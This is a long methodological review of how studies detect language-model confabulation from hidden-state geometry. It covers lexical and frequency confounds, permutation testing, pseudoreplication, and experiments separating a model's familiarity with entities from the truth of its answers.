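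| Group | Seen in training | Has a code to recall |
|---|---|---|
| Taught | about 1,000 times | yes |
| Exposed | about 1,000 times, with a different random code each time | no |
| New | never | no |

Identifier frequency could not explain a difference between the taught and exposed groups, and knowing a code could not explain one between the exposed and new groups.

The basin centres introduce another bias, because they come from questions about the taught identifiers. A taught identifier has its own centre nearby, while an untaught one can only be close to another identifier's centre. This could produce a lower margin for taught identifiers even if the model had learned nothing.

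The bias is easier to see in a second test, which used 196 questions about capitals, languages and continents and no extra training. Liang and colleagues built centres only for the 149 facts that the model got right, so the correctness labels determined which facts received a centre. They found that the margin separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 1.000, but centres for 149 randomly chosen facts might separate those facts from the other 47 almost as well.

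When the centres came only from questions about capitals, the AUROC was 0.171 for languages and 0.528 for continents. Pooling those two subjects gave 0.849, higher than either alone, so the pooled figure must come mainly from differences between the subjects.

The bias does not explain every result. The AUROC of 0.993 came from a model that had learned the codes from 53 different phrasings. When Liang and colleagues trained the same set of weights on a single phrasing, the model recalled all the codes they tested in that phrasing, but the margin's AUROC fell to 0.434. A model can therefore have learned a fact without showing this geometric sign of it.

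In one version of the experiment, the margin's AUROC rose from 0.500 at the input to 1.000 at layers 29 and 30. This rise doesn't work as an embedding control, because the hidden state comes from the position just before the code, where prompts with the same phrasing all have the same token, so the AUROC at the input had to be 0.5. The rise does show that the signal depends on information from earlier tokens, but it does not distinguish knowledge from familiarity with the identifier.

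### Adjusting for wording statistically

When researchers cannot match the wording, they can measure it and estimate how much of the signal remains. A partial correlation is the correlation between two variables after removing what a third variable predicts about each:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Let $x$ be the detector's geometric score, $y$ whether the answer is a confabulation, and $z$ the rarity of the wording. If the partial correlation between $x$ and $y$, controlling for $z$, stayed close to their original correlation, rarity as measured by $z$ could not explain the signal.

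Lu and colleagues use this method to study why models invent answers more often for some relations than for others. Their predictor is relational linearity, which is how well a single linear formula turns a model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. For example, the relation between a star and its constellation is more linear than that between a company and its chief executive. Across 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and the rate of invented answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 in four models.

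They then checked whether the form of the questions could explain this. Controlling separately for the lengths of the question template, the subject's name and the whole prompt left partial correlations of 0.682 to 0.687. They also had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate every made-up subject on five scales, including how invented, real and fictional it looked, without giving it the answers or the linearity scores. Controlling for each rating in turn left partial correlations of 0.669 to 0.695.

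These controls make length and an artificial appearance unlikely explanations for the result. The number of plausible answers to each question is a stronger alternative explanation, since a model can guess a continent more easily than the name of someone's father. When Lu and colleagues controlled for the effective number of answers, the effect of linearity was still positive but no longer statistically significant (p = 0.088). They also could not measure how often each relation appeared in the models' training text, which they list as a remaining confound.

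Statistical adjustment removes only the effects of confounds the researcher has measured, and removes them only partly if the measurement is rough. Suppose rarity correlates at 0.7 with both a geometric score and confabulation, and is the only link between them. The score and confabulation then correlate at 0.49, and adjusting for true rarity reduces this to zero. If the available estimate of rarity correlates at only 0.7 with the true value, adjusting for the estimate leaves a partial correlation of 0.33, which a reader could easily mistake for a signal of confabulation.

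Adjusting for token frequency can also discard part of the signal that a detector should use, because rarity is a cause of confabulation. If all the famous names are common and all the invented ones are rare, the data contain no famous and invented names of similar frequency to compare. The adjusted result then depends on the statistical model's assumptions about names that the study did not include.

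### Testing the best layer fairly

If a researcher tested 32 layers for a signal, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%, if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower, but it is hard to calculate directly.

A permutation test can estimate it from the data. The researcher finds the best layer's AUROC, shuffles the labels, finds the best layer again, and repeats the last two steps many times. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles match or exceed the original AUROC, the p-value is

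$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}$$

The test has to choose the best layer again after every shuffle of the labels. Keeping the original layer would compare the best of 32 results with single results, which makes the p-value too small. The same applies to any other choice that depends on the labels, such as the clipping level, the measure, or whether high or low values indicate confabulation. If a method builds reference points from correct answers, as Liang and colleagues do with basin centres, it has to rebuild them after each shuffle too.

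The shuffles should also match the study's design. If the answers are paired, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs. If the data cover several subjects, shuffling within each subject keeps differences between subjects from counting as a signal.

A simpler safeguard is to choose the layer using one part of the data and measure the AUROC on the rest. The test is more demanding if the two parts cover different topics, such as athletes for choosing the layer and cities for testing it. All prompts about the same person should stay in one part, or the test would contain near-copies of the examples used to choose the layer.

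Neither method protects against a lexical confound. If invented names are rarer throughout the data, the difference will be statistically significant and will also appear in the held-out portion. These tests show that the groups differ, but the other controls are needed to find out why.

### Counting prompts rather than tokens

Tokens from the same text are not independent observations. For each kind of prompt, Korun's experiment produced about 900 tokens from only 15 prompts. If one prompt leads GPT-2 into an unusual subject, all 60 tokens of the continuation may be unusual. Treating them as 60 independent observations is called pseudoreplication.

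A standard formula shows how much this matters. With $N$ tokens in groups of $m$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between tokens in the same group, the effective number of observations is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

If 15 prompts each contribute 60 tokens, a correlation of 0.1 between tokens from the same prompt reduces the effective sample size from 900 to about 130. A correlation of 1 would reduce it to 15.

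Korun compared tests that treated tokens as independent with tests on one average per prompt. The token-level tests gave significant results 4 to 16 times as often. The gap was largest for the measure of how closely a hidden state aligned with its nearest cluster. On that measure, ambiguous and technical prompts differed significantly in 80% of runs with token-level tests and in 5% with prompt-level tests.

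Repeating an experiment with new random seeds does not test whether the result depends on the particular prompts, because every run reuses them. In a follow-up study, *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, Korun (2026) rescaled the hidden states so that their main directions had equal variance. With 15 prompts of each kind, one measure of cluster membership differed significantly between the groups in 90% of 20 runs. After Korun added 15 new prompts of each kind, this fell to 5%, so the earlier result reflected the original prompts.

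Korun traced this false result to the 16 directions in which GPT-2's hidden states vary most, which contain 98% of their variance. Stable rank and the participation ratio depend mainly on the same directions, so they could also give false results on a small set of prompts. The finding that hidden states are shorter after technical prompts was more robust. They were still the shortest on average with 30 prompts of each kind, although the differences remained significant in only a minority of runs.

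### An ordered protocol

The order below puts cheap tests first, so that a researcher can abandon a weak detector before training any models.

1. Before looking at any results, write down the measure, which vectors it covers, how it treats the first token, which direction should indicate confabulation and how to choose the layer.
2. Fill all four cells of the crossed design. Use each name and answer in both true and false items wherever possible, and search for the invented names in the training text if it is public.
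3. Grade the answers that the model actually gives, and separate confabulations from refusals and correct answers.
4. Calculate how well length, token frequency and combination frequency predict the labels on their own. Do the same for a strong output-confidence baseline. Continue only if the geometric measure improves on all of these together.
5. Apply the measure to the input embeddings of the names or answers. If it separates the groups as well there as in later layers, word choice is a sufficient explanation.
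6. Apply it to lists of the same names and to scrambled versions of the texts. A signal of the same size in the lists cannot be a response to false claims.
7. Compare true and false items separately within the frequent wording and within the rare wording, and adjust for any differences that remain.
8. Reduce the data to one score per prompt. Test the result on topics that played no part in choosing the layer, and repeat every label-dependent choice within each permutation.
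9. Repeat the experiment with new prompts as well as new random seeds.
10. Teach a model arbitrary facts about randomly assigned identifiers, and include a group that it sees equally often without a fixed fact to learn. If the measure separates these two groups, the frequency of the identifiers cannot explain the signal.

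## A three-way comparison of famous, obscure and invented names

Brzezinka's study of the Polish Bielik models measures the lexical confound directly, because it includes obscure real people and places alongside famous and invented ones. It puts 504 questions to each of four models, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The questions cover 42 names of each kind in each of four fields. Brzezinka records activations for all 504 but samples answers only to the 126 questions about athletes. A question about a person takes the form "Kim jest Robert Lewandowski? Odpowiedz jednym zdaniem." ("Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence.").

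The two main measures are the inverse participation ratio and activation entropy, which describe how activity is spread across the neurons of a single vector. For each comparison, Brzezinka reports whichever measure does better, at its best layer.

### Why the study reads the end of the question

Brzezinka takes the vector at the last token of the prompt, several tokens after the name. The name's own tokens gave slightly better separation, but a rare string can produce unusual activity there just by being rare. Every question in a field ends with the same token, so any difference between names at that position has to come through attention.

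This choice reduces the influence of wording but doesn't remove it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same last-token state, so in principle the final vector still identifies the name. A coarse measure of spread may not detect the difference, but information about individual words does survive in usable form. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) predicted how concrete a noun is from the last token's state. The predictions correlated with human ratings at about 0.98 when the noun ended the prompt and about 0.80 when other words followed it.

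### The three comparisons

The table gives AUROCs for athletes. The last row gives the AUROC that only 5% of label shuffles exceeded. Brzezinka again chose the best layer and measure after each shuffle.

| Comparison | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.946 | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.972 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.989 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.699 | 0.741 | 0.824 | 0.806 |
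| Famous and invented, by token count alone | 0.681 | 0.681 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.701 | 0.713 | 0.705 | 0.709 |

Choosing the best layer cannot explain the results in the first row. None of 10,000 shuffles reached the observed values. When Brzezinka chose the layer and measure on half of the names and tested them on the other half, the AUROC still averaged 0.928 to 0.970. A probe trained on the hidden states scored slightly higher than the measures of spread, at 0.990 to 1.000, against a shuffled-label threshold of 0.72 to 0.74.

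The second row is the most informative because famous and obscure athletes all have real names with ordinary Polish spelling. The measures still separate these two groups about as well as they separate famous names from invented ones, so they can't be responding mainly to the oddity of made-up names. Name length doesn't explain the result in the two larger models either, where token count alone separates famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of only 0.518. In the two smaller models, which split text differently, it reaches 0.694.

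If the signal reflected only familiarity, the third row should be near 0.5, since the models know little or nothing about either group. The 1.5B model's result is no better than its shuffled-label threshold, but the other three are higher. Brzezinka concludes that some property of the invented names affects the activations, perhaps their spelling patterns or how plausible they look. He treats 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper bound on the lexical part of the signal. Partial familiarity with the obscure names could also contribute.

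Models also behave similarly towards rare and non-existent things. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested language models on more than 60,000 made-up terms and names. They compared how the models declined to answer questions about made-up and real concepts, and concluded that made-up concepts can stand in for rare real ones.

Each comparison uses its own best layer (35, 24 and 47 in the 11B model), so the table does not show that a single spread score ranks all three groups. The AUROCs also do not show which group in each comparison had the more widely spread activity. Brzezinka recommends treating widely spread activity as the warning sign, but the same figures could arise if unfamiliar names had more concentrated activity in some models or layers.

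### Why the upper bound does not cover frequency

If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82 corresponds to a shift of about 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations, and 0.946 to 0.984 corresponds to 2.3 to 3.0. Despite the size of this gap, the comparison of obscure with invented names can only bound the effect of properties on which those two groups differ. Both groups consist of rare combinations, so comparing them provides little evidence about the effect of a name's frequency, which is how famous names differ from both.

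Combination frequency alone could produce the pattern in the table. For example, a score might depend only on this frequency and fall by 0.9 standard deviations for every tenfold drop. If famous names occurred 1,000 times as often as obscure ones, and the gap between obscure and invented names were equivalent to another factor of ten, the score would separate famous from obscure names with an AUROC of 0.97 and obscure from invented ones with 0.74. These values are close to what Brzezinka found. However, the score would have to respond quite steeply to frequency, and the study has no counts of the names with which to test this.

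The famous names are very likely much more frequent than the obscure ones. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted the names and aliases of 2,000 entities in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo, a model with public training data. The counts had a rank correlation with Wikipedia pageviews of 0.82 for people and 0.83 for places. Those figures are high partly because the sample contains only the 200 most and 200 least frequent entities of each type. Among the 200 least frequent people, the correlation was 0.003. Pageviews therefore separate frequent names from rare ones, but matching two sets of obscure names by frequency would require counts from the training text itself.

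An English experiment has the same gap. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that one attention head in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993. They take this as evidence against a superficial cue because the two groups have similar surface forms, but their examples include France and Nauru, whose names surely differ in frequency. They also found that the length of the name's input embedding alone classified entities as real or invented with 83% accuracy. This cue is purely lexical because no layer has processed the name at that point.

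### The same names in other models

Brzezinka repeated the experiment with the same names and questions on two models from Google's multilingual Gemma-4 family, the smaller E4B and the larger 12B. Averaged over the four fields, the AUROC for separating famous from invented names was 0.83 in E4B and 0.91 in 12B. For separating famous from obscure names, it was 0.90 in E4B and 0.95 in 12B.

The signal separated famous from invented names well for cities and writers, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 1.00, but less well for athletes and musicians, at 0.66 to 0.87. Many of the famous athletes and musicians are known mainly in Poland, and Gemma-4 seems to encode little information about them. Under strict grading, the smaller model gave correct answers for 3 of the 42 famous athletes and the larger one for 7.

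A name's spelling and character length are the same for every model, so they cannot easily explain why the names separate less well in Gemma-4, though differences in how the models split names into tokens might contribute. Brzezinka's explanation is that the measures follow how familiar a model is with a name, not whether the researcher labelled it famous. A frequency account predicts the same result, because a Polish midfielder's name must make up a smaller share of multilingual training data than of Polish training data.

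A follow-up study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), comes closer to an experiment on exposure. It uses two PLLuM models, which are Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B with further training on Polish text but the same architecture and tokens. After that training, the rank correlation between a probe's familiarity score and the Wikipedia pageviews of Polish names rose from 0.193 to 0.359 in the Llama model and from 0.102 to 0.277 in the Mistral model. The correlation for the measures of spread also rose, by 0.223 and 0.094 respectively.

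The names were identical before and after, so the change must come from the training. However, Polish text both supplies facts about Polish people and repeats their names. Separating those two effects would require something like the group of identifiers that a model sees often but with a different random code each time.

### Names at every level of popularity

Comparing celebrities with invented people makes the task easy. Brzezinka's follow-up tested twelve models from four families on 1,200 real Polish names, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia popularity, and 240 invented ones. The invented names closely matched the real ones in token count, and token count separated the two groups no better than chance in the pooled data.

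The measures of spread did much worse on this set. They separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.746 in Bielik-11B and 0.657 to 0.707 in the largest models of the other three families. A classifier that used only the letter sequences in each name reached 0.786. Trained probes reached 0.859 to 0.934, so the hidden states contain information that the spelling does not, but the measures of spread recover too little of it to outperform the spelling-based classifier.

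The drop is consistent with the earlier result, because most of the real names in this comparison are not famous, and obscure names were already hard to tell from invented ones. It means that the AUROCs above 0.94 describe a comparison between extremes, while users' questions are likely to include many names from the middle of the range.

The graded names also show how closely the signal follows popularity. In a pilot with the 336 real names from the first study, familiarity scores had an average rank correlation of 0.75 with pageviews. This alone doesn't establish a gradual relationship, because a score that only separated 42 famous names from 42 obscure ones, and ranked them at random within each group, would also give a correlation of about 0.75. Brzezinka states that the correlation persisted within the famous group, which would be evidence of a gradient. On the new set, where popularity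 varies evenly, the correlation for the measures of spread was 0.37 to 0.43 in the Bielik models and at most 0.19 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3.

Brzezinka acknowledges that the follow-up did not control for how often the parts of the names occur, their letter sequences, or how natural they look as Polish names. The new set therefore reduces the problem of name length, but token frequency and combination frequency remain possible confounds.

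### Effective rank and the choice of measure

The measures that worked best in the Bielik study describe the neurons of a single vector rather than counting directions. The study's main test of effective dimensionality in the usual sense was effective rank, which Brzezinka computed from the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens. It was unstable. The table shows AUROCs for famous versus invented athletes, with each hidden-state measure at its best layer. First-token entropy is the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer and needs no hidden states.

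| Measure | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse participation ratio | 0.936 | 0.984 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| Activation entropy | 0.946 | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.896 |
| Effective rank | 0.742 | 0.942 | 0.673 | 0.692 |
| First-token entropy | 0.725 | 0.718 | 0.681 | 0.830 |

Effective rank clearly beat first-token entropy in only one model. In the 7B and 11B models, it scored below the level that the other measures reach 5% of the time when labels are shuffled. It did not peak at a similar depth across the four models, and it was also the weakest hidden-state measure in the other three fields. The success of single-vector measures therefore doesn't show that invented names make hidden states spread over more directions.

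One likely reason is that most rows of the matrix come from the question, whose words never change, so the few tokens of the name have limited influence. A longer name also adds rows, which can raise effective rank whatever the name refers to. Token count alone reached 0.61 to 0.68 on these athletes, not far below effective rank in three of the four models.

Two other measures, neither based on counting directions, did better. Attention entropy, which measures how evenly a token's attention is spread over the preceding text, scored 0.84 to 0.99. Logit-lens entropy is the uncertainty of the prediction a model would make if it stopped at a given layer. Its score rose with model size, from 0.72 in the 1.5B model to 0.98 in the two largest.

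One weakness of the single-vector measures is that their results depend on how Brzezinka clips large activations. Brzezinka used the 99th percentile throughout, which was the most favourable of the four settings tried. At that setting, the better of the two measures reached 0.944 on the 1.5B model, compared with 0.910 at the 95th percentile, 0.890 at the 99.9th and 0.905 with no clipping. A loss of three to five points would not threaten the main finding, but Brzezinka ran this check only on the smallest model and only on athletes, and the best layer changed with the setting. The better measure also changed with model size, from activation entropy in the 1.5B and 7B models to the inverse participation ratio in the 11B model, so a user who chose one in advance could expect somewhat lower figures.

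### Other fields and the wording of the question

The result holds beyond athletes. Famous names separated from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.991 to 1.000 for cities, 0.946 to 0.978 for writers and 0.951 to 0.984 for musicians. Token count was a weaker confound in these categories, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.64.

Brzezinka also trained probes on one category and tested them on another. The AUROC was at least 0.985 for transfers between athletes, writers and musicians, but transfers involving cities were much less reliable. A probe trained on cities scored 0.637 on athletes in the 7B model, and another scored 0.652 on musicians in the 11B model.

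Questions about cities began with "Czym jest" ("What is") instead of "Kim jest", so the field and the wording changed together. To separate them, Brzezinka asked about both cities and writers with "Co wiesz o...?" ("What do you know about...?"). Probes trained on writers then scored 0.999 to 1.000 on cities in all four models.

Brzezinka attributes the large drops to the wording of the questions, which fits the results for probes transferred from writers to cities. But probes transferred from cities to writers still scored only 0.825 in the 7B model and 0.816 in the 11B model, even with identical questions. The worst of the original results also came from probes trained on cities, so the wording probably explains only part of them.

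The follow-up tests the effect of wording more cleanly because it keeps the names the same and changes only the words around them, from "Kim jest" to "Who is". Brzezinka trained probes on one version and tested them on the other, using names left out of training. The probes kept 98% to 100% of their AUROC in the Bielik models but 74% to 93% in Gemma-4. These tests used trained probes, so they don't show how well a threshold on a measure of spread would carry over to a new question format.

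### Refusals

The study labels names rather than answers, which would be a problem if the models often declined to answer. The Bielik models gave only two refusals and one hedged answer in 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, although two thirds of the questions were about people who were obscure or did not exist. Bielik models therefore almost always confabulate when asked about an invented athlete.

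The instruction to answer in one sentence may discourage refusals, but it does not prevent them. Given the same questions, Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. In the follow-up, Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B produced no refusals in 1,600 answers each. A model can therefore answer every question without refusing, even when its activations separate famous from unfamiliar names almost perfectly.

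### Right and wrong answers about famous athletes

The measures of spread did much worse when the task was to find wrong answers among famous names only. Under the strict grading, the four models, from smallest to largest, gave correct answers about 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. The separation of famous from invented names, however, was already close to its maximum in the smallest model.

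Brzezinka also used a more lenient grader and tried three thresholds for how many of five sampled answers had to be right. Eight of the twelve combinations of model and threshold had at least eight athletes counted as right and eight as wrong. In those combinations, the better measure of spread had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.78. With only 42 names and a free choice of layer and measure, chance could easily produce AUROCs this high. In the 11B model, with nine athletes counted as wrong and 33 as right, the best result for spread was 0.681, slightly below first-token entropy at 0.701. The spread result came from layer 1, where the model has done very little processing, which suggests noise. A trained probe reached 0.929 on the same athletes, but Brzezinka treats this as suggestive because only nine were counted as wrong.

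Semantic entropy, computed from five sampled answers, predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.776, 0.829 and 0.872 in the 4.5B, 7B and 11B models. The 1.5B model got no athlete fully right, so it has no AUROC. Semantic entropy detected unfamiliar names with AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.83. Brzezinka concludes that semantic entropy is better at detecting errors, while measures of spread are better at detecting unfamiliar names.

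However, the semantic entropy AUROCs for correctness cover all 126 athletes, and including the obscure and invented ones makes the task easier. Suppose every correct answer concerned a famous athlete. A score that perfectly separated famous athletes from the others, but ranked the famous ones at random, would then have AUROCs for correctness of 0.84, 0.86 and 0.89, higher than those of semantic entropy in all three models. The comparison in the first study therefore doesn't show that semantic entropy is the better detector of errors.

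The follow-up compares the methods on the same 240 real names. In Bielik-11B, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.805, the probe with 0.764 and the measures of spread with 0.675. PLLuM-12B showed a similar gap between semantic entropy and spread, 0.782 against 0.656. In Qwen3-14B, spread scored higher than semantic entropy, 0.866 against 0.806, but that model was right about only seven of the 240 names. These figures still mix popular and obscure names, so part of the 0.675 in Bielik-11B may reflect differences in popularity.

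## Familiarity with an entity versus truth of the answer

A geometric signal that remains after every control for wording could still reflect how familiar a model is with a subject rather than whether its answer is true. A model may recognise Barack Obama but give the wrong birthplace, or fail to recognise an obscure novelist but guess the right nationality. The Bielik results suggest this difference between familiarity and truth, because the measures of spread separated famous from unfamiliar athletes far better than they separated right from wrong answers about the famous ones.

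### Features for known and unknown names

Models represent their familiarity with an entity internally, and it affects their behavior. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and a feature is active when it contributes to the sum.

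They asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then took the hidden state at the last token of each name and scored every feature:

$$s = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of unknown or known names on which the feature is active. A score of 1 means the feature is active on every unknown name and no known one. Reversing the sign gives a score for known-entity features. Ferrando and colleagues chose the feature whose lowest score across the four kinds of entity was highest, which ruled out features that work only for films or only for songs. The best features were in the middle layers.

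The unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and the known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Token frequency cannot explain the difference between the two film titles, because "20 Angry Men" also consists of common words. The frequency of the whole phrase could explain it, since "12 Angry Men" is far more common. Labelling entities by what the model can recall measures knowledge more closely than labelling them by fame, but known names must still be more frequent on average.

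Steering provides better evidence that the features matter. It adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model runs. Adding the unknown-entity direction, at about twice the typical length of a hidden state, made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question about unknown entities. In one example, the model also declined to say where LeBron James was born. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model gave a date of birth for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

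The attention heads that extract facts from an entity's name paid less attention to the name when the unknown-entity direction was strong, even if the model knew the entity. This is part of how these directions influence whether the model attempts an answer. Strengthening the known-entity direction does not supply a fact the model hasn't stored, such as a birthday, and an answer attempted without the stored fact is a confabulation.

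Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature whose activation just before the model starts to answer separates right answers from wrong ones. The best one in Gemma 2B reached an AUROC of 0.73 and is also active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown". The test mixed familiar and unfamiliar entities, so some of the 0.73 probably reflects familiarity.

### Directions that reduce confabulation

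Ardoin and colleagues searched the hidden states of Llama 3 8B for a single direction that separates questions about real things from questions about invented ones. They reduced the layer 14 hidden states to a few main directions of variation, averaged each group in that smaller space, mapped the two averages back to the original space and subtracted one from the other.

The distinction transfers well between most subjects. A classifier trained on questions about celebrities was right 95.8% of the time on the other seven categories, and one trained on proteins was right 93.9% of the time. Questions about celebrities and proteins share almost no vocabulary, so the classifier cannot be relying on particular words. However, invented names of both kinds are rare, and a classifier that detected rarity would transfer just as well.

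One control comes close to testing whether the signal only reflects familiarity with a name. Ardoin and colleagues trained the classifier on prompts that contain a name but require no knowledge of the person, such as a request for the last letter of "Marie Curie". It then did little better than chance on the original questions. They conclude that the signal is a response to being asked for facts and does not only reflect whether the name is known. However, training on medical questions, which do require knowledge, also gave only 51.2% on the other categories. A failure to transfer can therefore mean that the method picked an unhelpful direction, so it does not rule out an effect of the names themselves.

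Steering along the direction from the celebrity questions lowered the confabulation rate in the other categories. The steered model replied that there was no such disorder when asked about the non-existent "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder". Moderate steering left most answers about real things intact, but extreme steering made the model deny real entities too. Like the features in Gemma, this direction affects whether the model says it doesn't know. The experiment did not test whether the direction separates right from wrong answers about real people.

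### Refusals form a clearer cluster than confabulations

Labelling each answer as correct, wrong or a refusal allows a more direct test. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B and got 235 correct answers, 402 wrong ones and 147 refusals. At layer 14, the three groups overlapped heavily. By layer 28, the last, the refusals formed a distinct cluster that was visible without labels. A small group of confident confabulations also separated, but the wrong answers as a whole did not.

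Kazei compared each probe with classifiers that used only the question's text, its subject area and its expected difficulty. A probe that separated refusals from wrong answers was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers. All the refusals came from questions about events after the model's training data ended, but the margin was still 9.6 points within those questions. The margin was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B and an inconclusive 2.2 points in Llama 3.2 3B.

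In predicting correctness, the probe's advantage in Qwen was only 2.4 points, and among obscure facts the probe did 2.5 points worse than the text. Both differences were within the noise. Kazei also searched a dictionary of 32,768 features. One feature was active on every refusal and on 49% of wrong answers, but none marked confabulation in a comparable way. The dictionary captured only about half of the variance in these hidden states, so a marker could exist outside it.

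Kazei interprets confabulation in Qwen as an ordinary attempt to answer without the necessary fact. Steering results fit this view. Pushing the hidden state towards refusal made 97% of wrong answers open with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but only 30% became refusals. Pushing it away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers correct.

Llama 3.2 3B is an exception to the weak results for correctness. On PopQA, its correctness probe beat the text classifiers by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen. But those classifiers had no information about how famous a name was beyond clues in its words, and PopQA deliberately covers a wide range of popularity. Some of the Llama probe's advantage may therefore reflect how familiar the subject is to the model.

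### Errors that use the same process as recall

Some wrong answers depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish these from errors that have little connection to the subject. If a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the error draws on a real association with the city where he lived and worked. But if it gives Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston, the answer may just be a plausible city.

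The researchers had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. They called the error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

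They then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs. The first three rows are trained probes, and popularity is the subject's average monthly Wikipedia pageviews.

| Information used | Associated, Llama | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Llama | Unassociated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
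| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Popularity alone detects unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do, without access to the model. Much of the probes' success could therefore come from differences in popularity. Popularity is useless for detecting associated errors, but the last-token probe still does somewhat better than chance on them. Hidden states may contain a little information about correctness beyond familiarity, though too little for a reliable detector.

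The definition of the two groups exaggerates the contrast. An error counts as unassociated when the subject had little influence on the output, and weak influence is likely to show in the last token's hidden state. The cut-off is also an average, so many correct answers must fall below it too.

Cheang and colleagues also measured something close to spread. In early layers of Llama, the last-token states within each group had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to 0.5 for unassociated errors. Suppose every pair of vectors in a large group had the same length and the same cosine similarity $c$. The first singular direction would then account for a share $c$ of the total, so

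$$\text{uncentred stable rank} \approx \frac{1}{c}$$

This gives about 5 for correct answers and 2 for unassociated errors. Guesses about unfamiliar subjects would then be more concentrated than correct answers, contrary to the idea that recall is compact and invention spreads out. The researchers attribute this to the last-token states staying close to what the shared sentence template produces when the subject provides little information. The result describes a collection of prompts, so it does not show how widely the tokens of a single made-up answer would spread.

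### Right and wrong answers to the same question

A stricter test compares a model's right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds the subject's familiarity constant. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* while retesting SAPLMA, the trained probe that outperformed sampling methods in *OpenHalDet*.

The probe's original test used templated sentences, many of them obviously false, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". With Llama 2 7B, its average accuracy at the best layer was 0.83. Servedio and colleagues replaced the false statements with ones that the model found nearly as probable as the true ones, or more probable. A probe trained on the new statements still reached 0.77, so probability alone does not explain its success.

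For the same-question test, they asked each model TriviaQA questions ten times each and kept those it answered correctly about half the time. The probe's average accuracy fell to between 0.56 and 0.59, depending on the model and layer, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The fame of the subject and the wording of the question couldn't improve its accuracy, because they were the same for right and wrong answers. This suggests that much of a probe's accuracy elsewhere comes from differences between questions.

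The test is also unusually hard because it selects questions on which the model's knowledge is unstable. Another language model graded the answers, which adds some noise, and both tested models are old and fairly small. A low score here does not prove that hidden states contain no information about truth.

Unfamiliar statements can also disturb a model's judgement of true ones. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this in 21 models in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They used made-up statements such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" and familiar fictional ones about places such as Bikini Bottom, from a children's cartoon. In one experiment, they retrained a probe with one of these sets labelled as true, then counted how many real truths it had accepted before but now rejected. The median was below 2% for city locations,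 4% for medical treatments and 8% for word definitions.

Unfamiliar content changed the models' answers much more than it moved a probe's boundary of truth, which shifted only slightly. When 100 made-up statements came before the question, the models stopped accepting a median of 49% to 67% of the truths about cities and definitions that they had accepted before. With fictional statements, the figure was 17% to 34%.

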